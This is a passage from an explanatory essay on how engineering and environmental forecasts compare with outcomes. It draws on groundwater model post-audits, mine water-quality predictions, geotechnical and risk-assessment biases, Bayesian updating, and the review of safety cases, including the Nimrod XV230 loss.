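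Errors cancelled in a 1965 forecast for the Blue River basin in Nebraska. Hydrologists forecast how far the basin's water levels would fall by 1982, and the measured declines were roughly similar in size. The US Geological Survey reports in *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* that the forecasters had greatly underestimated irrigation. With the actual pumping, the 1965 model would have predicted much larger declines than those measured.

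Alley and Emery (1986), in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, trace the model's error to two probable causes. The storage coefficients, which describe how much water the aquifer releases as its level falls, were too low. The model also took almost all the pumped water from storage, when more of it probably came from other sources. For a given amount of pumping, the model therefore predicted too large a drop in well water levels. It probably also predicted too small a reduction in streamflow, and there is some evidence of this.

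At the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota, the modellers were wrong about where the pumped water would come from. They predicted that 98 to 99 percent of it would leak in from an aquifer above. The actual share was 33 percent, according to *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota*, and another 35 to 53 percent flowed in sideways through the Sundre aquifer itself. The model covered only part of the water system, so its artificial boundaries affected the results more than the modellers expected. It would still have counted as a good model given the data available when they built it.

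Hydrologists call such a picture of the site, with its layers, boundaries and flows, a conceptual model. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimates that new data overturned the conceptual model in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses, though he describes the evidence as limited. This is a share of all analyses, so it can't be used to work out how many forecasts missed because of a wrong conceptual model. The share may well be higher among forecasts that missed badly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits in which none of the models had predicted accurately. They name a wrong conceptual model and changes in conditions that the modellers did not anticipate as the two typical causes.

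A wrong conceptual model is hard to detect beforehand because it can often be made to fit past data well (Bredehoeft 2003, *From Models to Performance Assessment*). Suppose a groundwater model omits a stream that supplies a fifth of the pumped water. The modeller can still match the records by setting the storage coefficient too high. If heavier pumping later dries up the stream, the water table will fall faster than the model predicts. According to the USGS, post-audits commonly show that modellers fitted their model to too short a period, before pumping was heavy enough to reveal such effects.

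Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, recommend developing several conceptual models side by side and rejecting those that new data contradict. This should help, since a team that has built its software around one conceptual model is reluctant to start again. But nobody can list every possible conceptual model of a site, and Carrera and Pool (2014), in *Addressing Conceptual Model Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Model Prediction Errors*, argue that such methods depend heavily on the modeller's ingenuity in proposing alternatives.

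Before builders cut a motorway through Silkeborg in Denmark, hydrologists predicted how much water would have to be pumped out to keep the excavation dry. Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard (2023), in *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions*, found that the predicted volumes were close to the actual ones, but that the original model's uncertainty estimates were too low.

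Kidmose and colleagues also revised the model in stages. They first tested the original version against the new data. They then corrected the geology, using what they had seen in the exposed slopes of the excavation, and refitted the model to the old measurements. In a further version, they also fitted it to the pumping records from construction. The root-mean-square error in water levels over time fell from 2.38 to 1.79 metres with the new geology, then rose to 2.26 metres in the last version, probably because the model now had to match the pumping as well. If they had made both changes at once, they would have seen only a slight fall in the error, and not that the two changes had opposite effects.

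These cases may not be typical. Kidmose and colleagues searched the literature and found very few post-audits of groundwater models, and hydrologists may be more likely to revisit a site where something went wrong.

### Whether a match can prove a model right

The Blue River forecast would have passed a simple comparison with the measured water levels. Oreskes and colleagues argue that no such comparison can prove a model of a natural system true. Their example is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding the person at home does not prove that it is raining, since they might be working despite fine weather. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the same mistake, known as affirming the consequent.

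The second part of the argument is that a model of an aquifer can't be proved correct, because proof is possible only in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where the rules fix everything that matters. An aquifer is an open system. Hydrologists know its properties at a few boreholes and have to guess the rest, and even their measurements depend on assumptions. More than one model can therefore fit the same data, and errors can cancel without anyone noticing. A model that fits the past can also fail later, because small errors grow or conditions change. Agreement with data can make a model more credible, especially if the observations are numerous and varied, but Oreskes and colleagues think models are mainly useful for exploring "what if" questions and deciding what to measure next.

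Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, had already reached a similar conclusion and wanted hydrologists to stop using the words "validation" and "verification". Six years earlier, Konikow himself had called the Arizona post-audit a valuable way to verify a model. USGS told its staff to adopt the new terminology in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), but added that changing the words would not change how much confidence a model deserves.

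One reply is that engineers never wanted proof. Oreskes and colleagues quote the hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and two co-workers, who "will be satisfied with engineering confidence". Oreskes and colleagues call this honest, but expect the public to react to it very differently than to a claim that a model is "verified".

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, goes further and argues for testing whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose rather than whether it is true, since modellers simplify deliberately and usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. Adequacy depends on who uses the model, how and in what circumstances. For example, a storm-surge model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who use it in their usual way are very likely to predict correctly whether the sea will exceed a dangerous level at certain places within 48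 hours. A model's success at one purpose may be weak evidence that it is adequate for another.

The groundwater model used to design a clean-up system at a military ammunition facility, for example, was inaccurate but good enough for the design. The designers used it to plan wells that would contain the contaminated water. *A Post Audit of a Model-Designed Ground Water Extraction System* (Andersen and Lu, 2003) found that, about a year after the system started, it was containing the water over the required area, although water levels had changed less than predicted.

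Oreskes and colleagues are right that a match proves nothing for certain, but an owner can usually decide whether to rely on a forecast without certainty. Parker's test is more practical because investigators can count successes and failures at a defined task. It helps less with a nuclear waste repository, because confirming a forecast would take many millennia, as Nordstrom (2012) notes in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*. For shorter forecasts, the Blue River case suggests that investigators should rerun the model with the actual conditions even when the original forecast looks right.

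### Water pollution at American mines

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) covers a whole industry, while studies of groundwater forecasts usually cover one site. Hardrock mines produce metals such as gold and copper, and the rock they expose can release acid and toxic metals into streams and groundwater. Before approving a major mine, American federal agencies often have to publish an environmental impact statement that forecasts the mine's effect on water.

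In *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, Maest and Kuipers identified 183 major metal mines that had operated since 1975, of which 137 were subject to the federal law on environmental review. A conference paper from the project, *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, covers the impact statements of 70 large mines and compares the forecasts with actual water quality at 24 of them. Among those 24, nearly all the mines that were close to water and had at least a moderate potential to release acid or contaminants had water-quality problems during operation. Regulators can use this pattern because they can check both risk factors before a mine opens.

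Earthworks' *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines*, a summary for general readers, states that problems were worse than predicted at the vast majority of mines. It adds that in practice nobody compared the forecasts with the results or adjusted the models after failures. *Report blames faulty modeling, regulatory failures for U.S. mining water pollution* (Kosich, 2006) reports that the research found that the problems came from failed mitigation as well as faulty predictions.

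Mitigation deserves a separate check because a modest shortfall in it can have a large effect. Suppose rock exposed by a mine would release 1,000 kilograms of copper a year, and the forecast assumes that a treatment plant will remove 95 percent of it, leaving 50 kilograms to reach the river. If the plant removes only 80 percent, 200 kilograms reach the river, four times the forecast. The chemists predicted the release from the rock exactly, so replacing their model would not improve the forecast for the next mine.

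Mining companies have grounds to question the study. Earthworks, an environmental group, commissioned it and paid for it with help from a foundation grant, as Kuipers and colleagues disclose. The 24 mines are about a third of the 70, so the result depends on how the researchers chose them. Some of the forecasts are also decades old, and methods may have improved since. The funding justifies checking the work but not dismissing it, and impact statements are public, so a sceptic could repeat the comparison with a random sample of mines. The choice of mines matters more than the funding, because researchers can only compare forecasts with outcomes where someone monitored the water, and regulators may demand more monitoring where they already suspect a problem.

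More recent evidence suggests that better software has not removed the older kinds of error. Bekesi (2025) reports the common faults that five government hydrogeologists found in more than 40 groundwater models for mines: missing or incorrect data, mistakes in the conceptual model, and mistakes in turning it into a numerical one. They reviewed the models and not the outcomes, so their list shows what can go wrong but not how far the forecasts missed.

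### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast can also miss because people acted on it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic forecast that persuades so many drivers to take another road that the predicted congestion does not appear. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in the 1920s that this effect made economic forecasting invalid. In 1954 other economists replied that a forecaster can, in principle, find a forecast that remains correct after people react to it.

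Whether a forecast can stay correct once people react to it depends on how they react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a simplified Covid-19 example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing always prevents the infections, which otherwise always occur. A forecast of 90 percent therefore leads to few infections and a forecast of 10 percent leads to many, so no forecast can be right. If officials reacted gradually instead, so that a forecast of F led to many infections with probability 1 − F, a forecast of 50 percent would be correct but of little use to them.

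The remedy is to make a separate forecast for each action, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts can be correct whatever officials decide. Suppose an engineer warns that each of ten bridges has a 30 percent chance of failing in a flood within ten years, or 2 percent if the owner reinforces it. The owner reinforces eight, and over the decade one of the other two fails. The 30 percent forecast applied only to the two unreinforced bridges, where the expected number of failures was 0.6, so one failure is no surprise. A critic who applied it to all ten bridges would have expected three failures and might wrongly call the warning exaggerated.

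Two bridges are a weak test, and the owner probably reinforced the ones in the worst condition, so the two left unreinforced may have been safer than the rest. Physical evidence from the reinforced bridges can help. If a flood washes away the riverbed below a reinforced bridge's old foundations, the bridge would probably have failed without the work, and the investigator can count this in favour of the warning. Requiring such evidence also makes it harder for a forecaster to excuse every false alarm by saying that the warning must have worked.

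### Only approved designs get built

Owners and regulators normally reject a design if its forecast risk is too high. Its real accident rate then remains unknown, so investigators see outcomes only for designs with acceptable forecast risk. This can make an unbiased forecaster look optimistic.

Suppose an analyst assesses 200 designs. Half would cause 4 accidents per million operating hours and half would cause 8. The analyst's forecasts are too low by 2 in half the cases and too high by 2 in the other half, so they have no bias overall. The regulator approves any design with a forecast of 6 or less.

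| Number of designs | True rate | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2 | Approved |
| 50 | 4 | 6 | Approved |
| 50 | 8 | 6 | Approved |
| 50 | 8 | 10 | Rejected |

The 150 approved designs have an average forecast of 4.67 and an average true rate of 5.33, so they cause 14 percent more accidents than forecast. This comparison leaves out the 50 dangerous designs that the regulator rejected because the analyst overestimated their risk. If the regulator lowers the limit to 5, only the first 50 designs pass, and they cause twice as many accidents as forecast. The stricter limit reduces the approved designs' average true rate from 5.33 to 4, but makes the forecasts look much worse.

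Such a gap is not enough to conclude that the analyst's method is biased. People living near the approved plants still face more risk than forecast, so the regulator should account for the gap when telling them what to expect.

Selection may explain part of the mine results, since a company that forecasts serious pollution is less likely to get a permit. But if the agencies approved nearly every application, few pessimistic forecasts are missing from the sample and selection explains little.

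The best protection is to keep the forecasts for rejected designs and test some of those designs in settings where failure would do no harm. Prediction contests avoid the problem because the organisers run the test whatever the entrants predict.

Selection can also hide accidents after approval, because owners close systems that fail. All eight damaged reactors that Raju counted have shut down permanently. An investigator who studied only the reactors now in operation would miss all of those accidents, so a fair comparison has to include the accidents and operating years of closed plants.

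## Why engineering forecasts lean towards optimism

When regulators reject every design with a high risk forecast, even an unbiased analyst's forecasts for the approved designs can look optimistic. But many forecasts are already too low before a regulator sees them. The remedy depends on the cause. If the analyst left out a type of accident, adding it to the analysis would help, but correcting an overestimate of a backup pump's reliability takes better data on pumps.

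### Accidents that nobody listed

A quantitative risk assessment adds up the frequencies of the accident sequences the analyst identified. No frequency is negative, so leaving one out can only lower the total. Suppose an analyst finds three ways for a chemical tank to burst, with frequencies of 2, 3 and 5 per million years, and misses a fourth with a frequency of 10. The forecast is 10 per million years but the true figure is 20, even though all three estimates were correct. An analyst who forgets a way for operators to stop an accident will overestimate the total, but the plant's owner has good reason to point out that mistake.

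Suokas and Pyy compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the plants' accident and incident records over the following years. Rae and colleagues report that the comparison revealed significant gaps. The analysts had been best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying management and design problems. Rae and colleagues also examined nine published peer reviews of risk assessments, six of which reported at least one major omission, such as natural disasters, human error or organisational failures.

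Analysts can also list every component and still miss how they interact. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a review of risk analysis for large geotechnical systems, attributes many dam incidents to unlucky combinations of fairly ordinary events involving equipment, control systems and operators, citing the investigations at Oroville Dam in California and Edenville Dam in Michigan. Event trees and fault trees are poor at revealing such combinations because the analyst has to think of each one before drawing it.

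In the ground, the missing item may be a weak layer that the drillers did not hit. Christian (2007), in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*, works through a case in which an engineer gives a 50 percent chance that a site contains soil that would turn fluid in an earthquake. If the layer exists, each boring has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If it does not, each boring has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. After one boring that finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the layer exists:

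(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.42

After three such borings, the probability that the layer is there is still 29 percent, so an engineer who now leaves it out of the model may well be omitting a real hazard.

### Safeguards that work on paper

Analysts multiply the failure probabilities of successive safeguards, so an error about one safeguard affects the whole result. Suppose a plant has two shut-off valves, each of which fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, they fail together one time in 10,000. But if one in 20 failures of the first valve comes from a cause that also disables the second, such as a power cut, they fail together about one time in 1,700. An analyst who assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of six, even with the correct failure rate for each valve.

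The most extreme figure that Rae and colleagues have seen is a 1 in 10⁷² chance that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analyst had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, in which case a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt would give that figure. But one bad batch of steel could weaken all twelve. If that made all the bolts fail in one system out of 100,000, the true probability would be at least 67 orders of magnitude higher.

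Rae and colleagues judge from their own experience that mishandling such dependencies is the most common flaw in probability calculations. They also cite Beer's review of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports, which confirmed failures with a shared cause in 11 percent of them. Accident reports rarely refer to the original risk assessment, so this figure does not show how often analysts had overlooked the shared cause.

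Some safeguards that forecasts rely on do not exist. Rae and colleagues' list of flaws includes invalid assumptions about how well mitigations work, and two of the nine peer reviews reported this flaw. In one assessment that they read themselves, a hazard was rated acceptable because of a mitigation detailed in another section. According to that section, the project had abandoned the mitigation because of technical problems, and no alternative was proposed. Safeguards that do exist can deteriorate, as some of the water treatment at American mines did, or may be weaker than promised.

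### Inputs from favourable conditions

Engineers often measure materials and components in better conditions than those they will face in use. In Dubai, Poulos predicted how test piles would respond to steady loads and to loads that rose and fell repeatedly. His strength predictions for the steady pull-out tests were conservative. For the repeated loads, he reports that he significantly underestimated how far the piles would creep upward once the loads exceeded about one meganewton. He had expected this prediction to be less accurate because he had only limited laboratory data on how repeated loading weakens the grip between pile and ground, and had to fill the gaps with judgment.

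The contest entrants at Ballina who used the drainage properties of undisturbed clay made a similar mistake. Risk analysts make it too when they consider a plant only in normal operation and ignore start-up, maintenance and ageing. The environment can also be harsher than assumed. The Fukushima plant's design allowed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Modelling suggested that one of 15.7 metres was credible, and the tsunami that caused the accident was 14 metres.

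Assumptions that people think are conservative can turn out to be optimistic, and Rae and colleagues cite research on fire safety in which this happened. In a hypothetical case, an analyst might assume a fast-growing fire because it releases more heat. But a fast fire also sets off the alarm sooner, so a slow, smouldering one could kill more people.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecast can have a good central estimate and still understate the risk. The invented record for a road embankment gave a median settlement of 200 millimetres and a 7 percent chance of more than 300. If the engineer had wrongly halved the standard deviation, that chance would have come out as only 0.2 percent.

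The best-known evidence that experts make their ranges too narrow comes from an embankment north of Boston. In 1974 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled extra fill on it until it failed. Seven recognised experts predicted how much fill this would take. Each gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian recounts them.

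The embankment failed under 18.7 feet (5.7 metres) of extra fill. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet (4.8 metres), which Christian considers good, especially since failure depends on the total height of the embankment and not only on the last addition. But none of the seven experts' 50 percent ranges contained the true value. The experts also gave minimum and maximum values, and only three of the ranges between these contained it. For several experts, this range was no wider than their 50 percent range. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that "minimum" and "maximum" are "essentially meaningless unless related to relative likelihood or probability."

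If the experts had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven of their 50 percent ranges would have missed only one time in 128. That figure overstates the evidence for overconfidence, because all seven ranges were for the same outcome. However, 26 members of the audience also gave 50 percent ranges, and 16 of those (62 percent) contained the answer, so a less confident person could easily have allowed for the outcome. Christian does not know why the audience did better. They had much less time to work on the problem, which may have made them more cautious about their estimates.

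The experts underestimated the embankment's strength, so their error was on the safe side. Forecasters can therefore be overconfident even when their best estimate isn't optimistic. Overconfidence makes them underrate the chance of any surprise, including a dangerous one.

Small samples have the same effect. Christian generated six random values for the speed of shear waves in soil, which engineers use to estimate the soil's stiffness. Many real projects have no more data than that. The values came from a distribution with a mean of 240 metres per second and a standard deviation of 24, but the sample had a mean of 223 and a standard deviation of only 14. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the mean, calculated from those six values, would run from about 209 to 238, which excludes the true mean of 240.

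### Targets, approval and slow feedback

Analysts can reach a target without falsifying anything. Suppose the limit is one accident per million years and the first calculation gives three. The analyst has multiplied three uncertain failure rates and can defend a value one third lower for each. The new result is 3 × (2/3)³, or about 0.9, which is below the limit, so the analyst stops looking for errors. If the first result had been 0.9, the analyst might never have re-examined the inputs, and any that were too low would have stayed in the assessment.

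Rae and colleagues list results that exactly meet an external target as a sign of a contrived assessment. Two of the nine peer reviews reported contrived results. These were the National Academy of Sciences' review of Space Shuttle risk assessment after the *Challenger* accident, and the Lewis Committee's review of WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, which described "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". A figure just below the limit can also be genuine, because designers tend to stop improving a design once it meets the limit. The recorded versions of the assessment can help a reviewer tell whether a result is contrived. If the figure fell because the design changed, the result may be genuine, but if only the inputs changed, the reviewer should ask why.

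Pressure to win approval can also affect which risks an organisation counts. In *Dam Failure in Benefit/Cost Analysis*, Baecher, de Neufville and Pate (1980) observed that the economic case for a dam normally left out the possibility of failure, in effect setting its probability at zero. They pointed out that dams thought to be well built "fail with depressing regularity." The omission made dam projects look safer, much as NASA managers' very low estimates of risk did for the Shuttle. But it is hard to prove that incentives caused either error, because an analyst who forgot a failure mode would produce the same number as one who concealed it.

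Analysts have little chance to discover such errors, because serious accidents are too rare to expose them within a career. Rae and colleagues note that risk assessment has no built-in way to detect errors and depends on expert review. They found little evidence that this review is effective.

### Where caution makes forecasts too pessimistic

Geotechnical forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In 2011 Christian and Baecher listed the ten most important unresolved problems in geotechnical risk. According to Garai, Vadai and Kovacs (2024), in *Why Failures in Geotechnics Are Less Frequent Than Predicted?*, the first was why failures happen less often than calculations predict.

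These calculations treat the strength of the ground as uncertain and estimate the probability that it is lower than the load. Suppose a slope has a safety factor of 1.5, based on its estimated average strength. Soil test results often have a coefficient of variation of 30 percent or more. At 30 percent, the standard deviation of the safety factor is 0.45. The slope fails if the factor drops below 1, which is 1.11 standard deviations below the mean. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the probability of failure is 13 percent.

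Real slopes fail much less often. *Risk assessment and dams* (2019) describes curves that convert safety factors into failure probabilities. One point, taken from the record of conservatively designed earth dams, matches a safety factor of 1.5 with one failure per 10,000 years, or about a 1 percent chance of failure over a century.

Part of the explanation is that the scatter in the test results exaggerates the uncertainty about the slope. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* points out that some of the scatter comes from testing errors. Whether a slope slides also depends on the average strength along a long surface, where weak and strong spots partly cancel out. If these two effects reduce the coefficient of variation to 15 percent, the calculated probability of failure falls to 1.3 percent.

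Engineers also build a margin into the strength value they use. *Time capsule for geotechnical risk and reliability*, by Chwała, Phoon and colleagues, explains that Eurocode 7, the European standard for geotechnical design, calls for a "cautious estimate" of the average soil property. Engineers who use statistics must choose a value so that the chance of a worse one is at most 5 percent. If the engineer in the example used a strength 20 percent below the true average, the real safety factor is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9, and the probability of failure falls to about 0.1 percent.

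Garai and colleagues calculate that counting this hidden margin raises the overall safety factor of designs under Eurocode 7 from about 2 to about 3. They worked from the standard's rules, not from failure records. Their calculation shows that the margin is large, but not that it explains the whole gap.

Removing too much uncertainty would make the forecast optimistic again. In the example, 0.1 percent is already below the 1 percent inferred from the dam record, although that record may include failures from other causes. Errors that affect every test equally do not average out. If an instrument always reads 20 percent too high, the average of a thousand readings will also be 20 percent too high. A long levee is only as strong as its weakest section, so its average strength can be misleading.

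### Why the Emirates Towers settled so little

Poulos predicted about four times the settlement that the two Emirates Towers in Dubai showed during construction, and caution may have been only a small part of the reason. He used the same soil stiffness that had worked fairly well for single test piles. He later considered four explanations: settlement before the measurements began, a different loading schedule, slower drainage than expected, and an overestimate of how much the piles affected one another. From what he knew about the construction, the first two seemed unlikely, and he judged the last the most likely.

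Each loaded pile pulls down the surrounding ground and the neighbouring piles with it. The computer program represented this with an interaction factor, which is the settlement one pile causes in another as a fraction of the first pile's own settlement. If a pile has 100 neighbours with an average factor of 0.10, it settles 1 + 100 × 0.10, or 11 times as much as it would alone. With an average of 0.02, it settles three times as much. Using 0.10 when the true average is 0.02 would therefore make the forecast for the building almost four times too high, although the error would be too small to notice between two piles.

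Poulos had assumed that the ground midway between piles was as soft as the ground right beside them. Soil is stiffer where it deforms less, so the piles probably affected each other less than he calculated. Exaggerating this effect may also explain much of his overestimate for the grain silos, which stood on 697 piles. A simpler calculation that treated the piles and the soil between them as one deep foundation agreed much better with the measured result, although he already knew that result when he made the calculation.

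Overcautious habits can also persist without feedback, because nobody investigates a foundation for being too strong. Poulos designed the Dubai piles using friction values about twice those common in the United Arab Emirates at the time. When engineers tested the piles, even his values proved conservative. Without the tests, local designers could have kept using twice as much pile as they needed.

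Dutch engineers suspect a similar problem with flood defences. *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, by Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok, reports a common impression that the official method overestimates some failure probabilities, and compares its results with experts' estimates. This is a reasonable check because dikes rarely fail, but the Boston experts' narrow ranges are a reason not to treat expert opinion as the correct answer. *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, by Rae and Alexander, questions whether using experts, or combining several opinions, justifies the extra confidence people place in the result.

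### What decides the direction of the error

Whether a forecast is too high or too low depends largely on what it covers. Engineers who calculate the risk from one well-known mechanism with cautious inputs tend to overestimate it, while analysts who try to add up every possible cause of an accident tend to underestimate the total because their list is incomplete. For the same dam, an engineer may overestimate the chance that the slope will slide, while the estimate of total risk is too low because nobody considered that a power cut could jam the spillway gates during a flood.

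Forecasts also depend on who suffers from each kind of mistake. Designers have a reason to be cautious because they are blamed for a collapse but seldom for extra concrete. A company that needs a permit has a reason to be optimistic because it may lose the project if it forecasts too much risk. Entrants in prediction contests have neither incentive, but most of those who predicted the capacity of the Ballina footing overestimated it.

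It is therefore reasonable to expect forecasts of a complex system's total risk to be optimistic, especially when the system's owner wrote them, but this is a poor general rule for foundations. Nobody has measured the balance between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts across engineering as a whole, so how well a particular method has predicted a particular quantity in the past is a better guide than a general belief about engineers.

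### Correcting the next forecast

The simplest way to correct a forecast is to multiply it by the measured bias. Suppose an engineer has used one method on 16 embankments built on similar clay. The geometric mean of the model factors is 1.2, and the logarithms of the factors have a standard deviation of 0.28. For the next embankment, the method predicts 200 millimetres of settlement, and pipes under the embankment will crack if it settles more than 300 millimetres.

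The corrected median is 1.2 × 200, or 240 millimetres. The bias is estimated from sixteen cases, so its logarithm has a standard error of 0.28/√16, or 0.07. This raises the total standard deviation slightly, to √(0.28² + 0.07²), or about 0.29. The 300-millimetre limit is therefore ln(300/240)/0.29, or 0.77, standard deviations above the median, and the chance of cracked pipes is about 22 percent, up from 7 percent before the correction.

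Correcting a forecast with a multiplier works only while the forecasting method stays the same. If the engineer has since switched from average to cautious soil values, multiplying by 1.2 counts the same margin twice. Engineers who know that a reviewer will raise their forecasts may also start lowering them in advance. For accidents that the forecast left out, a multiplier is a last resort, since it raises the total without showing the owner what to fix.

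When a project has no such record, the forecaster can use the results of similar projects by other people. The forecaster tabulates how far the outcomes of those projects differed from their forecasts and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. This method is called reference-class forecasting. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, popularised it, mainly for costs and schedules. For example, if 80 percent of comparable past tunnels cost no more than 1.5 times their estimates, an owner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should set aside 1.5 times the new estimate.

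Critics such as the construction researcher Peter Love argue that many cost overruns come from later changes to what is being built, rather than from a biased first estimate. If so, past overruns are a poor guide to a project whose plans are unlikely to change. A forecast based on past projects also depends on which projects the forecaster counts as similar. Water Power Magazine's *Frequency of occurrence of dam failures reported in the literature* lists eight older counts of dam failures and gives the unweighted average of their rates, 4 per 10,000 dam-years. Adding up all the failures and dam-years instead gives about 0.5 per 10,000, because one Japanese count supplies 97 percent of the dam-years. The same table therefore supports two forecasts that differ by a factor of eight. Even the lower one is a better starting point than zero, but the forecaster should choose the comparison group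 before seeing which choice favours the project.

Engineers can also correct a forecast while they build. Ralph Peck named this practice the observational method in 1969. As Christian summarises it, the engineer considers how the project could go wrong, plans a response to each possibility, takes measurements during construction and operation, and changes the design or the building process if the measurements show that this is necessary. Engineers plan the responses beforehand because there may be no time to do so once the ground starts to move.

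Bayesian updating adds probabilities to this method. Suppose surveyors find that the embankment has settled 150 millimetres after six months. The engineer expects half of the 18-month settlement to occur by then, so the reading implies a final settlement of 300 millimetres. Because that fraction is uncertain, the logarithm of the implied settlement has a standard deviation of 0.20. Bayes' theorem weights the corrected forecast, which has a median of 240 millimetres, and the reading by one over the square of their standard deviations, or about 11.9 and 25. The reading gets 68 percent of the weight, so the new median is 240 × (300/240)^0.68, or 279 millimetres. The standard deviation falls to 1/√(11.9 + 25), or about 0.165.

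| Forecast | Median (mm) | Chance of more than 300 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 200 | 7 percent |
| After multiplying by the measured bias | 240 | 22 percent |
| After the six-month reading | 279 | 33 percent |

The forecast is now more precise, but the danger to the pipes has increased. If the engineer had planned to delay laying them whenever this chance exceeded 25 percent, the delay would start now.

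*Settlement Predictions of a Trial Embankment on Ballina Clay* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tests Bayesian updating and two older methods that extend the measured settlement curve into the future. All three gave results close to the measurements, and more readings improved the estimate of the final settlement. The Bayesian forecast agreed with the observed settlement using only the first 215 days of readings. One of the older methods, Asaoka's, compares each reading with the one before, and its accuracy depended strongly on the interval between them. The embankment had been finished for years when the paper was published, so the methods were tested on past data rather than used to make forecasts during construction.

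Christian lists practical limits to the observational method. Field measurements are expensive, and the engineer needs access to someone who can authorize changes midway through the project. Some regulators and members of the public also demand certainty at the start, though this may be changing in places. Designers of highway projects in Washington State give officials a range of possible costs and completion dates, and Christian reports that the officials are comfortable with this. The method also works only if there is time to act between the first warning and the damage. An embankment on soft clay may settle for years, but a brittle slope can fail within minutes of its first unusual reading, so the slope's designer still has to rely on a safety margin chosen in advance.

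## Reviewing a safety case after the system is in use

A safety case is an argument, so a reviewer has to check it claim by claim. This takes longer than subtracting a forecast from a measurement, as surveyors do with an embankment. But a reviewer can find a false claim years before it contributes to an accident, which gives the owner time to act.

### Turning an argument into claims that can fail

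The work starts before the system enters service:

1. Split the top claim into the smaller claims that support it, and write down the assumptions that connect them.
2. For each claim and assumption, name an observation that would contradict it.
3. Set a threshold, and state the exposure over which someone will count.
4. Name the person who collects the data and has the authority to act on it.
5. Decide what a breach of the threshold triggers.

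Suppose a company stores solvent in a tank and claims that overfilling will cause at most one spill in 500 years. It argues that the level will rise past an alarm point at most twice a year, that operators will stop the pump within ten minutes at least nine times in ten, and that an automatic valve will close at least 99 times in 100 when they are late. This gives at most 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 spills per year. The multiplication assumes that nothing delays the operators and disables the valve at the same time.

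| Claim or assumption | Observation | Threshold | Responsible | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two alarms a year | Alarm log | 6 or more in a year | Operations manager | Find the cause before the next filling |
| Operators respond in time nine times in ten | Time from alarm to pump stop | 4 late in 15 alarms | Shift supervisor | Fill only with a second operator present |
| Valve closes 99 times in 100 | Monthly test | 2 failures in 36 tests | Maintenance engineer | Stop filling until the valve is replaced |
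| Alarm and valve fail independently | Weekly check of their level sensors | Both wrong at once | Safety engineer | Recalculate with one safeguard |

If the claims are true, each numerical threshold gives a false alarm about 2 to 6 percent of the time. Stricter thresholds would catch problems sooner but would also cause more unnecessary stoppages. The company should settle the last column in advance, along with the definition of a miss.

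Suppose that after three years the log shows five alarms each year and three late responses in total. The valve has passed all 36 tests, the sensors have never failed together, and the tank has never spilled. Nothing has crossed a threshold. But if the claim about alarms were true, 15 or more in three years would happen only about one time in 700, so that claim is almost certainly false. The reviewer should therefore check the totals over the whole record as well as the thresholds.

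The other results are less informative. If the claim about operators were true, three or more late responses in 15 would still happen 18 percent of the time. The 36 successful valve tests rule out only failure rates above about 8 percent, so the 1 percent claim remains almost untested. With five alarms a year and the other figures unchanged, the expected rate is one spill in 200 years, or one in 100 years if operators are late one time in five. Counting spills would not have revealed any of this, because three years without a spill are very likely at any of these rates.

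### Nimrod: a hazard left open

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, his earlier review identified the pipe as part of a duct in a bay beside a fuel tank, and new evidence pointed to an overflow as the source of the fuel.

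Eighteen months before the fire, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team completed a safety case for the Nimrod. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

The Nimrod safety case listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 as H73. But BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", according to the summary of Haddon-Cave's findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The company had left 40 percent of all the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified. The problem was therefore more an unfinished assessment of the fire risk than a false claim about it. A reader could have seen that the work was unfinished by counting the open entries, without waiting for any operating data.

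A finished entry might have included the claim that fuel could not reach the hot duct. Every leak that maintenance crews found near the duct would then have been evidence against it.

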